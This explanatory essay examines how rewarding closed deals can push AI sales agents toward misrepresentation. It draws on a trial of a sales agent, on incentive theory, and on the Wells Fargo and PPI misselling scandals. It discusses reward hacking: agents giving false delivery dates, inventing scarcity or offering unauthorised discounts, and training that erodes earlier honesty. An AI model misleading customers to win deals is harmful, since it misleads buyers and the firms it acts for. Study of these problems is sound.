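# Deal-closure metrics and the hidden costs they reward in AI agent training

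## What is a deal-closure metric, and how does it reach an AI agent?

A deal-closure metric is a score that counts an agreement, a sale or a resolved case when it happens and leaves out what follows. Companies have long paid salespeople by such scores, and they now apply them to AI agents too. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write. It can search a catalogue, put an item in a shopping cart, agree on a price or close a complaint. The number of successes is usually the easiest figure to get when judging how well an agent does these tasks.

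Javo is a sales agent that works through a chat window on merchants' websites. It answers questions about the stock, recommends products, and can fill a cart or start a booking. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes how AISO Boost, which Tannenbaum founded and runs, trained Javo and then tried it on 100 live sites between May and September 2026. One measure in that trial was conversion, the share of visitors who ordered, booked, paid for a course, or became a sales lead that the merchant accepted as good. Conversion is a deal-closure metric because a visitor who orders counts once, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo that.

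The people who audited Javo's transcripts worked from a list of forbidden statements, with a sample of each. One sample reads "This sofa ships in 3 days", where the shop's own data give four to six weeks. Suppose an agent writes that to a shopper who is about to move house, and she orders the sofa. Conversion goes up by one. Two weeks later she has an empty living room. She rings the shop, waits on the line, cancels, and buys a sofa somewhere else. The shop has refunded her, paid an employee to take the call and probably lost her as a customer, and she has lost a fortnight. Conversion stays where it was. On that score this sale is worth exactly as much as one in which the agent gave the right date and the sofa arrived in week five. (The example is about scores and is no charge against Javo: the auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of the Javo messages they read.)

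The trial's main measure was less crude. It counted revenue per visitor, minus refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial ended, so the cancelled sofa adds nothing. That makes it a multi-period measure, a score that includes some of what happens after the deal. But if the shopper complains and keeps the sofa, the full price still counts. A holiday rental that a family booked in September and cancelled in December also counts in full, because the deductions stopped at the end of October. Tannenbaum lists repeat purchases and the long-run value of a customer among the things that could not be measured in five months.

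### Who bears the cost

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Javo's principal is the shop. The counterparty is the other side of the transaction, which is the shopper in Javo's case but could be a supplier or a rival negotiator in others. AISO Boost is the vendor, which supplies the agent, and its interests may differ from the shop's.

It is not always obvious who the principal is. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, distinguishes a general-purpose assistant, which people expect to help them reach an informed decision, from a merchant's representative, whose job is to bring about a legitimate commercial result. Amazon's shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), is harder to classify. Amazon presents it as a way to save customers time and money, and on the same page reports that people who use it while shopping are over 60% more likely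 to buy on that trip. A shopper who asks it whether a blender crushes ice may well think it is her own adviser.

A hidden cost is a loss that comes from how the agent won the deal and that the score does not count, whoever bears it. This definition excludes losses from ordinary bad luck. When a customer returns a sofa because it won't go up the stairs, the return is a hidden cost if the agent guessed the measurements, but part of the normal cost of selling sofas if the agent gave the correct ones.

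Some hidden costs fall on the principal, most visibly refunds and staff time. Another sample from Javo's audit list is "I can do 15% off if you order now", from an agent that has no authority to offer the discount. The shopper is pleased and conversion goes up, but the shop has given away part of its margin, perhaps to someone who would have paid the full price. The agent hasn't misled her about the sofa, so a hidden cost can arise without deceiving the customer. Churn, the loss of customers who cancel, lapse or don't return, is a slower loss. Eight of the sites in the Javo trial sold gifts or subscription boxes. On the day she joins, a subscriber who signs up on a bad recommendation and drops out after the second box looks the same as one who stays for three years.

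Other hidden costs fall on the customer, mostly through misrepresentation, which is a statement or omission that gives the counterparty a false belief relevant to the deal. One example from the audit list is "Only 2 rooms left", for a hotel with 14 rooms free. A guest who reads that may book at once instead of comparing prices for another evening. She may complete her stay without ever finding out, and the hotel loses nothing. The definition includes omissions because an agent can mislead with true sentences. For instance, it could praise the fabric to a shopper who has said she moves in on Friday, but leave out the six-week wait.

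Researchers who want to count misrepresentation need a narrower definition that they can check. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write sales pitches and looked for claims that diverged from the product description or contradicted it. Tannenbaum's auditors looked for statements that the shop's data on that day did not support, which could include a guess that turned out to be true. These definitions don't depend on whether the agent meant to deceive, which is useful because a language model can produce a false delivery date without anything that people would call a plan.

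Third parties can also be harmed. A competing shop that gave the honest delivery date loses an order to one that didn't. El and Zou observe that the public typically bears the harm from deceptive product claims, while the organisations that deploy the models may be held accountable only if a court finds them liable.

Who bears a loss matters because a principal has its own reasons to reduce losses on its books. A furniture shop that tracks revenue net of refunds will eventually see that its agent promises impossible dates. But a hotel won't learn from its revenue figures that guests booked because of a false alarm, unless those guests complain or stop coming.

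### How a reward changes a model

A language model writes a reply piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece and picks one partly at random, so asking it the same question five times gets five somewhat different answers. It calculates these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, which changes which replies are likely.

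In reward training, the model first produces several attempts at the same task. Something then scores each attempt. The score is the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. A training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the higher-scoring attempts become more likely and the lower-scoring ones less so, and then the cycle starts again with the next task. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers who want to do this to one of the company's models, calls the scoring part a grader and leaves it to the developer to write. (OpenAI has since closed that service to new users, though the method is in wide use.)

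Suppose one in ten of the model's replies ends with an offer to put the sofa in the cart, and these replies win more orders than the rest. After a round of training, perhaps one in eight ends that way. The next round then has more of them to reward, so they become still more common, even though nobody told the model to ask for the order. Replies that give a false delivery date become more common in the same way if they win more orders and the grader can't check dates.

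Someone therefore chooses what the grader checks. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half of the reward is for the right verdict and half is for the quality of the explanation, which a second model judges against the written policy. A sales grader could likewise reward accuracy if someone gave it the facts about the product.

In El and Zou's simple sales version of the loop, the model reads a description of an electronics product and writes two pitches for it. Twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a person with a given biography, choose the pitch they prefer. The program trains the model to make the majority's preferred pitch more likely and discards the other. The simulation has no deliveries, returns or second purchases, so the score cannot include them.

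Real customers may take days to answer, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that estimates what score a piece of text would get. They use its estimates as the reward instead of waiting for each customer's answer. Meta used this method to build AdLlama, which writes advertising text for Facebook, according to *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

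Javo's training took a related form. The company first trained the model to imitate sellers in recorded conversations, then gave it 190,000 pairs of seller messages from comparable moments in a conversation. In each pair, one message had come before a sign of progress (a stated intention to buy, a booking or a lead), and the other had come before the customer stalled or left. Training made messages of the first kind more likely. Some of the progress, such as a stated intention to buy, fell short of a sale, and the preferred message need not have caused it. The company also added 34,000 examples that teach limits, such as offering no discount outside the shop's policy and making no claim that is absent from the catalogue. Javo was therefore not trained purely on closed deals, and probably few commercial products are.

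### Three routes from the metric to the agent

A count of deals can shape what an agent does through training, which changes the model's weights and produces a trained agent. A company can also create a prompted agent by leaving the weights alone and writing the goal into the agent's instructions, the standing text that the model receives before the customer's first message.

The Javo trial had one of each. Javo's rival was GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model whose weights were left unchanged. A sales trainer spent up to 14 hours writing extra instructions for it, telling it to find out what the customer needs before recommending anything, answer objections with facts from the catalogue, and propose a concrete next step. *ChatGPT Can't Sell* isolates the effect of instructions more cleanly. Tannenbaum gave one small model the same invented product facts under two sets of instructions,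 one for a truthful general assistant and one for a responsible sales representative, and notes that the comparison concerns the instructions, not training or weights.

The remaining route is through people's decisions. A metric can determine which model a company picks, or how much the vendor earns, without entering the model's training or instructions. GPT-5.2 was chosen for the Javo trial because it scored highest among the leading models then available in a pilot run on SalesLLM, a test in which half the marks depend on how ready a simulated customer is to buy when the conversation ends. A vendor's payment can also depend on results. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports such terms for some large customers, and Salesforce offers contracts priced on the extra revenue when its AI helps salespeople close more deals, according to 董's Chinese-language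 report *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式*.

Amazon's figures for its shopping assistant also seem to be deal-closure metrics. Smith (2025), in *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, reports that the company credits the assistant with purchases made within seven days of a conversation, and on that basis expected more than $10 billion a year in additional sales. The seven-day window is meant to catch late purchases, but Smith mentions no deduction for returns. A year later, Amazon told investors that American users spend 50% more per order than non-users, according to Constantin (2026) in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*. People who ask about a product may already have been readier to spend. Companies can use numbers like these to decide how much money a product gets and what its engineers work on next, but neither article describes them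 as a training reward.

Such a metric can reach a single product by all three routes, or nearly all, as with Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained Fin with rewards based on whether real customer queries were resolved. Intercom also compares resolution rates and customer satisfaction when it chooses between outside models, according to OpenAI, which supplied some of them. 董 notes that Fin's customers pay only for completed tasks.

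Evidence about one route does not necessarily apply to another. A test of a prompted agent shows how a model behaves when told to sell, without further training. Different wording might give a different result, and deleting the instruction removes the goal. In a trained agent, the tendency is in the weights, so it can persist after the instruction is removed, and an instruction to be honest then has to overcome it. Training can also produce tactics that nobody would have written into an instruction, because it reinforces whatever scores well. A model that behaves decently when told to maximise sales might therefore not do so after being trained on a reward for sales.

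The inference is just as weak in the other direction. Because training is expensive, experiments on it often use small models. El and Zou's models had about eight billion weights each, far fewer than the models large companies deploy, and a larger model might respond quite differently to the same reward.

Payment affects the agent's conduct less directly than either. Paying a vendor per resolved case changes what the agent does only once somebody responds by retraining the model, rewriting the instructions or switching to another model. Picking a model by its score resembles a weak kind of training, since both keep whatever scored highest, but a buyer chooses among only a handful of models, while a training run selects from many thousands of attempts.

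Evidence from human salespeople is an even more distant comparison, because a person on commission wants the money and may be afraid of losing the job, while an AI agent has no wage or job to lose. But in both cases, a dishonest sale earns the same score as an honest one.

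## Why would rewarding closed deals produce misrepresentation?

Suppose a shop earns a margin of $100 on each sale and has 100 potential customers. If the sales agent describes the product accurately, 20 of them buy and one of those asks for a refund. Each refund costs the shop $150, which is the lost $100 margin plus $50 for handling the return. The accurate pitch is therefore worth 20 × $100 − $150 = $1,850. If the agent overstates what the product can do, 26 people buy and eight of them ask for refunds, so the pitch is worth 26 × $100 − 8 × $150 = $1,400. Overstating the product raises the number of sales by 30% but reduces the value to the shop by 24%.

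A salesperson who earns $20 per sale makes $400 from the accurate pitch and $520 from the overstated one. Customers lose as well as the shop, since eight people waited for a product, found that it didn't do what they were told, and sent it back.

The shop's loss also depends on those people complaining. With five refunds, the overstated pitch would be worth the same as the accurate one, and with four it would be worth $2,000. So if half of the eight disappointed buyers decide a return is too much trouble, both the shop and the salesperson gain from overstating, at least until those buyers stop coming back.

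### Effort goes to the task that pays

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave economists their standard model of an agent with several tasks. Say that a salesperson has two, closing sales and checking that the product suits the customer. The firm can count sales but can't measure how carefully she checks. She chooses how much effort to put into each task, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The firm pays her at a rate α₁ for results on the first task and α₂ for results on the second. She adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her as much as it pays:

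α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂

Here C₁ is the cost to her of slightly more effort on closing, and C₂ is the same cost for checking. The firm can't measure checking, so α₂ is zero. She still does some checking because Holmström and Milgrom assume that people don't mind a certain amount of work. But if both tasks draw on the same hours, more effort on closing raises C₂, so she does less checking.

The firm can allow for this when it sets the commission. The best rate is then

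α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the firm of slightly more closing, and B₂ is the value of slightly more checking. The fraction C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking she drops for each extra unit of closing. The numerator is therefore the value of more closing minus the value of the checking it displaces. The denominator reduces the commission further if she dislikes risk (r) and luck has a large effect on sales (σ₁²).

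Suppose an extra hour of closing is worth $50 to the firm but displaces half an hour of checking, which is worth $80 an hour. The lost checking costs the firm $40, so, ignoring luck, it should pay a commission of $10 for that hour, not $50. If checking were worth more than $100 an hour, the same calculation would give a negative commission.

Holmström and Milgrom use the model to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and easy to measure. The homeowner also cares about courtesy and attention to detail, which are much harder to write into a contract. If the job is worthless without them, the best contract pays a fixed sum, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk, because any bonus for speed would draw all of the contractor's effort into speed.

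The result reverses if the tasks help each other, meaning that C₁₂ is negative. Finding out what a customer needs may well make it easier to sell to her, and the sales trainer in the Javo trial told GPT-5.2 to do that first. Where this holds, a commission on sales also encourages care. The model therefore predicts neglect only where care takes time away from selling.

Neglect explains some misrepresentation, such as when an agent guesses a delivery date without looking it up. But it doesn't explain why an agent that has the correct date would give an earlier one, since writing "3 days" takes no more effort than writing "five weeks".

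### A count can be exact and still reward the wrong thing

George Baker approached the problem in 1992 by asking how closely a performance measure moves with the value that the firm cares about. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, sets out a simple version. The agent can do two things, e₁ and e₂. Their value to the firm is p₁e₁ + p₂e₂, but the firm pays on a measure equal to g₁e₁ + g₂e₂. If the agent's costs are ½(e₁² + e₂²), the best rate of pay works out as

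α = (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

The top line is large when the actions that raise the measure also raise value, zero when the two are unrelated, and negative when the measure mostly rewards harm.

In Holmström's main case, e₁ is real work and e₂ is "manipulation", which raises the measure just as much but does nothing for the firm. The formula then gives a best rate of one half. If the firm pays the full rate of one, the agent manipulates as much as she works. Her pay has to cover the cost of both, and that cost equals the full value of the real work. Even at a rate of one half, the firm and agent together gain only half of what they could have gained from real work alone.

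Overstatement is worse than the manipulation Holmström describes because it destroys value. In the 100-prospect example, an accurate pitch adds 20 sales and $1,850 compared with no pitch. Overstating adds six more sales but loses $450. As long as everyone in the shop is honest, sales and profit will rise and fall together, so a manager checking past records will find the sales count an excellent guide to profit. It stops being one when somebody learns to overstate. Baker's condition concerns how each available action affects the measure and value, and past records can't show the effect of an action nobody had yet tried.

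Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by two separate properties, distortion and risk. A count of sales can be low in risk but badly distorted. Its precision makes it attractive to managers, since there is little room for dispute about whether a customer placed an order.

### When one agent both finds customers and advises them

Neither of these models includes a customer who has to decide what to believe. Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) added one in *Misselling through Agents*. They use "misselling" to mean selling people products that don't fit their needs. In their model, a single agent has to find a customer and then advise her whether to buy. The agent has information she lacks about whether the product suits her. The firm sees whether a sale took place and may later receive a complaint if the product didn't suit her.

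Inderst and Ottaviani (2008) work through a simplified version in an appendix to the paper's manuscript. The firm pays the agent w₁ if there is no sale and w₂ if there is a sale and no complaint. It pays nothing if a bad sale leads to a complaint, which happens with probability ψ. The agent will turn away a customer whom the product doesn't suit only if

w₁ ≥ (1 − ψ)w₂

In words, the agent must earn at least as much for making no sale as a bad sale would bring on average. But the agent will go looking for customers only if

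μq(w₂ − w₁) ≥ c

where μ is the chance that a search turns up a customer, q the chance that the product suits her, and c the cost of searching. The first condition is easier to meet when the two payments are close together, and the second when they are far apart.

Suppose, for example, that a search costs the agent $10 and finds a customer half the time, and that the product suits 40% of customers. The commission, w₂ − w₁, must then be at least $50. If a quarter of bad sales lead to complaints, the firm must also pay a salary of $150, regardless of sales, to keep the agent honest. If half lead to complaints, a salary of $50 is enough.

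The firm has to pay so much because it can't tell why an agent made no sale. The agent may have found a customer and rightly told her not to buy, or may not have worked at all. Paying well for honest refusals would therefore mean paying idle agents well too.

A deal-closure metric amounts to setting w₁ at zero, because the agent gets nothing for refusing a bad sale. The first condition then fails for any positive commission, unless every bad sale leads to a complaint. A pure count also lacks the clawback that Inderst and Ottaviani assume, in which the agent loses the commission after a complaint, so it rewards even the bad sales that draw complaints.

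In the full model, the agent has only an imperfect idea of whether the product suits the customer and recommends it when the chance seems high enough. If q* is the lowest chance at which the agent still says "buy", b the commission and w the salary, then

b/w = ψ(1 − q*) / [1 − ψ(1 − q*)]

If one in four bad sales leads to a complaint, an agent whose commission is worth 11% of salary recommends the product when it has at least a 60% chance of suiting the customer. If the commission rises to 25% of salary, that threshold falls to 20%.

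Inderst and Ottaviani show that the firm itself will choose to tolerate some misselling. It accepts some sales it expects to lose money on, because a stricter standard would require a higher salary. An owner who sold in person would refuse those sales. The standard also falls when customers are harder to find, because the firm then needs a steeper commission to get agents to look for them. It rises if one agent finds the customers and another advises them. *Misselling (financial) products*, a related paper, concludes that a firm limited to paying commissions can enforce a standard of advice only if the standard isn't too high.

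The customers in the 2009 model are shrewder than many real ones. They can't see the agent's pay, but they correctly guess how much misselling to expect and won't pay as much as they would if they trusted the advice. This gives the firm a reason to restrain its agents. A shopper who types a question into a chat window may have no idea what the developer rewarded, and in that case the firm has less reason to restrain its agent.

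### Thresholds and deadlines

So far every sale has earned the agent the same amount. Many firms instead pay a lump sum for reaching a quota, a sales target for a fixed period. Suppose the shop pays a $1,000 bonus for 25 sales in a month. With 100 prospects, the accurate pitch yields 20 sales, too few for the bonus, while the overstated pitch yields 26 and earns it.

The quota also affects the timing and price of deals. A salesperson who has 24 sales on the last afternoon gains $1,000 from one more. If she controls the price, she will give up $90 of the shop's $100 margin to get it. A colleague who has no chance of the bonus with 12 sales, or one who has already passed 25, does better to ask buyers to wait until next month, when their orders will count towards a new target. Holmström describes such gaming as common and recommends a constant payment per sale where it does harm, because the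 next sale is then worth the same to the salesperson on any day of the month. Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a software vendor cut prices to close deals in the quarters that paid them best.

A constant payment also has a drawback, as Kishore, Rao and colleagues (2013) found at a pharmaceutical company in an emerging market. Its salespeople visited pharmacies, where orders immediately counted towards their pay, and doctors, whose prescriptions might help sales later but couldn't be traced to a particular visit. The researchers persuaded the company to replace a quarterly bonus for reaching quota with a commission on all sales above a lower quota. They set the terms so a team just reaching its old target would earn the same as before.

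Across 458 sales territories, productivity rose by about 24% and salespeople moved fewer orders from one period to another, but they neglected unpaid tasks more. Under the old plan, a salesperson who had reached her quota earned nothing from further sales that quarter, so she lost no pay by spending an hour with a doctor. Under the commission, spending that hour always meant giving up pay. This is a before-and-after comparison at one company, but the theory predicts both effects, and they suggest that reducing one distortion can worsen the other.

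An AI agent has no monthly sales deadline unless someone gives it one, for example by writing a target and a running total into its instructions. Training can create a different kind of deadline, because each practice conversation has to end. If the reward counts only orders placed before the end, the model gets the same score for a customer who wants to think it over as for one who walks away. Replies that press the customer to decide now will then tend to score better, even if she would have come back and bought the next day.

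### Which parts of the theory apply to a trained model

The 100-prospect example depends on very little psychology, so a theory of pay and effort can be relevant to a model even though it doesn't earn a wage or get tired.

Suppose a developer trains a model to sell the shop's product, and initially one pitch in a hundred overstates the product's merits. After each round, the training program keeps the pitches that sold and adjusts the model to produce the same mix in the next round. Overstated pitches sell 26% of the time and accurate ones 20%, so the odds of an overstated pitch rise by 30% each round. After 18 rounds more than half of the pitches are overstated, and after 30 rounds 96% are. Real training programs don't copy the mix so exactly, but they also shift the model toward overstated pitches. This can happen without the model wanting the sale or intending to deceive anyone.

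The argument requires that part of the job goes unmeasured, whether a model or a person does it. It also requires that the agent can influence what the customer believes about something she can't easily check. A sales agent with access to the stock records can do this whenever it answers a question about delivery.

The multitask model's idea of effort fits AI agents less exactly. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI systems by replacing the cost of effort with a fixed budget of computing resources, which the system divides among aspects of quality. This makes sense for tasks such as checking, since an agent limited to ten steps must choose whether to use a step to look up the delivery date or to ask for the order. But a false sentence takes about as much computation as a true one, so a limited budget doesn't explain overstatement.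 Baker's kind of distortion does explain it, and doesn't depend on scarce resources.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a way that needs checking. If every pair does, an agent with ten tools has at least 55 aspects of quality to check, ten for the single tools and 45 for the pairs. In a shop, one of these might be whether the agent grants discounts properly when it also controls the cart. Developers who add checks only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of these aspects. How fast the share shrinks depends on how many pairs interact, which Wang and Huang assume rather than measure.

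Risk aversion doesn't carry over to models, because a model doesn't depend on its reward for income. Holmström and Milgrom note that their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion. Its absence may make matters worse, because workers' dislike of risk is one reason firms keep commissions low, and Holmström points out that most employees are on fixed pay. Developers have no comparable reason to avoid training on sales alone. Luck still causes trouble in training because a noisy reward takes more attempts to learn from, which may tempt developers to use a quick, clean count of orders instead of a slower figure that includes refunds.

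The limit on punishment doesn't apply to AI training either. Inderst and Ottaviani assume limited liability, meaning the firm can withhold pay but can't fine the agent, which is why honest advice requires such a large salary in their model. A developer can give a bad sale any negative score, and can reward an honest "this won't suit you" without paying wages. In this respect, training an honest sales agent should be cheaper than employing one. But the developer still has to find out which sales were bad, and a count of orders doesn't show that.

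### Could earlier training in honesty resist the pressure?

Companies usually train a model to be truthful before anyone trains it to sell, and this might be enough to keep sales training from reinforcing misrepresentation. A program can only reward pitches the model makes, so it won't reinforce overstatement if honesty training has made it so rare that it never appears during sales training.

The arithmetic gives this reply limited support. Suppose overstated pitches start at one in a million instead of one in a hundred. If the run is large enough to produce any, they become the majority after 53 rounds instead of 18, so making them ten thousand times rarer only about triples the delay. In a small run, though, the first one may never appear. Besides making false claims rare, honesty training could teach a model to look up the facts reliably before it answers. If that habit helps the model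 sell, the sales reward would strengthen it.

In Wang and Huang's model, a number λ between 0 and 1 represents how much the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, compared with aims the system has already adopted from its developers. In a case where closing and accuracy are equally important aspects of quality, only closing might earn reward. If λ is 0.5 and quality grows with the square root of effort, a simple assumption about diminishing returns, the system then puts 80% of its resources into closing and 20% into accuracy, although an even split would be ideal. If λ is 0.1, the split is 55 to 45.

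Wang and Huang conclude that distortion is inevitable whatever the training method, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that λ is above zero. The size of λ for a given model has to be measured by comparing the model's behavior with and without the evaluation. If honesty training can bring λ close to zero, the distortion may be too small to matter.

In Holmström's lecture, a human agent may feel a moral dislike of manipulation but will manipulate the measure anyway if the firm rewards it strongly enough. The dislike reduces the manipulation without removing it. In his model, the commission leaves the salesperson's conscience as it was, and she would no longer have a reason to manipulate if the firm went back to a fixed wage. The AI case looks worse because sales training changes the same weights that earlier training in honesty had set, so it can erode that honesty.

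Developers can counter this by continuing to train for honesty while they train for sales. AISO Boost did so with Javo, but the trial had no version trained without the examples of limits, so we can't tell how much those examples helped.

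## Did sales quotas and commissions lead people to mislead customers?

For more than a decade Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, taught its branch staff ethics and also set them daily sales targets. Between January 2011 and March 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 employees for breaking its sales rules. The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four of the bank's independent directors prepared with the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers interviewed 100 people, searched more than 35 million documents and read 1,341 of the bank's files on employees who had resigned or lost their jobs over sales misconduct. The directors were partly judging their own board, and they blamed the managers below them more than themselves. But much of their evidence is internal emails and account data, which readers can assess separately from the directors'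 conclusions.

### Daily targets at Wells Fargo

The bank's strategy was cross-selling, which means selling more products to existing customers, such as a savings account, credit card or overdraft cover to someone with a checking account. According to the Los Angeles Times (2013), which interviewed 35 current and former employees, the bank reported an average of 6.15 products per household in October 2013, nearly four times the industry average, and its executives were urging staff to reach eight. The targets counted products opened, with much less regard for whether customers needed or used them, so this was close to a pure deal-closure metric.

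Wells Fargo's leaders set yearly sales goals for each region, and regional managers passed them down to the branches as daily quotas. People at the bank called these "50/50" plans, because the leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Tayan reports in *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal* that when a branch missed its target, the bank added the shortfall to the next day's target. For example, a branch with a target of 15 sales a day that makes 12 on Monday needs 18 on Tuesday. If it keeps selling 12 a day, it needs 27 on Friday.

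The yearly goals grew in a similar way. The bank expected more sales each year than the year before, and the previous year's total already included accounts that nobody wanted. Staff then had to open even more of those accounts to show growth.

Sales also affected pay. A bank spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that incentive payments for sales and customer service typically made up 15% to 20% of personal bankers' income and about 3% of tellers'. Tayan gives the bankers' figure as a share of salary. In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could receive $250 for the quarter, and one who averaged 11 could receive $500. Over about 63 working days, the extra $250 required about 125 more sales, or about $2 a sale. But a banker one sale short of the higher tier could gain the full $250 by making that sale.

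Employees' jobs were worth much more to them than the bonuses. Rita Murillo, who managed a branch in Florida, said her bosses threatened to fire anyone who was still falling short after two months. In the files the lawyers read, employees often said they cheated because of pressure to sell, and seldom mentioned bonuses. Wells Fargo's directors acknowledge that these explanations may be partly self-serving, but the explanations fit the rest of the directors' evidence. The case therefore shows more about quotas backed by the threat of dismissal than about commissions.

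### What staff did to meet the targets

Some employees misled customers face to face. One East Coast branch manager had learned to present debit cards as "coming with" an account while working on the West Coast. Erick Estrada, a Los Angeles banker whom Wells Fargo had dismissed, said that colleagues looked up customers with pre-approved credit and ordered cards without asking them, and that the branch manager blamed a computer glitch if a customer complained. A former manager in the Pacific Northwest said employees had talked a homeless woman into opening six accounts with fees of $39 a month.

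Staff often sold products without speaking to the customer at all. Sales without the customer's knowledge or consent made up 39% of the misconduct allegations that the bank recorded from 2008 to early 2016. Other employees signed up their relatives. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21. These accounts harmed the bank, which paid for them even though they were of no use to anyone.

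Nobody knows exactly how many accounts staff opened without permission. The estimate was about 2 million when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles in September 2016. In August 2017 Wells Fargo (2017) raised it to 3.5 million, about 2% of the 165 million accounts its consultants examined. The estimate rose mainly because the consultants had extended their review from about four and a half years to nearly eight. A refined method also raised the count for the original period from 2.1 million to 2.55 million.

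The consultants looked for suspicious patterns of use, such as accounts the customer never used. Some people willingly open an account and then forget about it, so the total probably includes accounts that customers had authorised. The method would also tend to miss accounts that customers opened because of a false statement and then used normally. The 3.5 million is therefore a rough count of apparently unauthorised accounts and a poor measure of how often staff misled people into agreeing.

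The 2016 settlement cost the bank $185 million. In February 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion to resolve criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, the bank admitted that its sales goals and pressure from managers had led thousands of employees to break the law, including by committing fraud, stealing identities and falsifying records. It also admitted charging customers fees they didn't owe and damaging some customers' credit ratings. By then, the board had cancelled or clawed back more than $180 million of senior executives' pay.

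### Rules, training and a whistleblower line

Wells Fargo forbade this conduct throughout. Its employee handbook said that splitting a customer's deposit across several accounts to earn more incentive pay was a violation. Tayan also lists an ethics programme and a confidential hotline among the bank's safeguards. In 2002 the bank set up a task force on sales misconduct, which produced training courses and a certificate. Most of the employees whom investigators later confronted admitted what they had done, and probably few of them thought the rules allowed it.

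Wells Fargo's own investigators had identified the problem by 2004. A manager in the investigations department wrote a memo on "gaming", the bank's term for manipulating or misreporting sales to meet a goal or earn a bonus. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and dismissals from 21 to 223. The manager wrote that staff gamed sales because they felt they couldn't reach their goals honestly and were afraid of losing their jobs. He or she cited two other banks that had far fewer such dismissals after revising their incentives, and recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or dropping its sales goals. The chief auditor and several other senior people received the memo, but the bank's directors found no sign that it went any higher.

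In an email that same year, Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, wrote that a bank that rewarded its staff only for sales per day was "asking for trouble". But she kept raising the sales goals until 2013.

The hotline and the investigators caught enough people that by 2013 the bank was dismissing roughly 1% of its branch-banking workforce each year for sales violations. John Stumpf, the chief executive, was pleased with that figure because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly. But it included only employees the bank had caught, and they were a new 1% every year. Managers treated each case as one person's dishonesty and left the targets unchanged, so each replacement faced the same quota as the person dismissed.

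### How staff falsified the checks on quality

Besides measuring sales, Wells Fargo surveyed customers about their experience in the branch and counted the results towards bonuses. In principle, poor survey results should have offset some of what a banker gained by pushing unwanted products.

Some employees responded by making sure unhappy customers never received the survey. They entered false phone numbers or replaced the customer's email address with their own. Estrada said that branch and district managers had told him to falsify angry customers' numbers. In one case the lawyers reviewed, a branch manager did this herself and told her staff to do the same. Together they removed at least 192 customers' phone numbers from the bank's records.

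Removing a few phone numbers can change a survey result a lot. If 80 of a branch's 100 customers are satisfied, its true score is 80%. If staff remove the phone numbers of 15 of the 20 who aren't, the score rises to 94% without any improvement in service. Stumpf relied on the bank's good survey results as evidence that the sales model was healthy. In a May 2015 email, he wrote that about two-thirds of the people losing their jobs for gaming had been gaming "the monitoring of the system", for example by changing phone numbers. He offered this as reassurance that the bank wasn't forcing products on customers. It should have worried him, because it suggested that the survey results were unreliable.

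The false details hid bad service, and according to the Department of Justice, the bank admitted that employees also changed contact information to stop customers from finding out about accounts opened in their names.

Another check was the funding rate, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token sum. An account with no money in it suggests that the customer didn't want it. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. For a time, a new account had to contain $100 before the banker received credit for the sale. Some bankers responded by moving money from a customer's existing account into the new one, or by depositing their own money and then withdrawing it. The bank called this simulated funding. The consultants identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts in which it might have happened.

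Even where the deposits were real, the funding rate check became another target. The head of the Arizona branches told a district manager to keep the rate above the required 87.5% but warned against aiming for 100%, because that would mean missing sales.

### Payment protection insurance in Britain

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers repayments for borrowers who fall ill or lose their jobs. British banks and other lenders sold it alongside loans and credit cards, and very large numbers of customers later complained about how the lenders had sold it. Firms paid these customers £38.3 billion between January 2011 and the end of 2019, according to *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation* from the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. The more recent figures come from 23 firms that accounted for 95% of PPI complaints. The regulator stopped updating the total during the pandemic,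 while firms were still working through claims, so the final sum must be higher.

In 2012 the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), reviewed how 22 banks, building societies, insurers and investment firms rewarded their sales staff. *Financial services and the risks to customers from sales staff financial incentives* (2012) reports that the incentive schemes at 20 of them increased the risk of misselling. The FSA's subsequent guidance, *Risks to customers from financial incentives*, adds that large potential bonuses were common and that most firms lacked effective controls. The FCA's *Risks to customers from financial incentives* (2014) describes most of the schemes in that review as likely to drive misselling.

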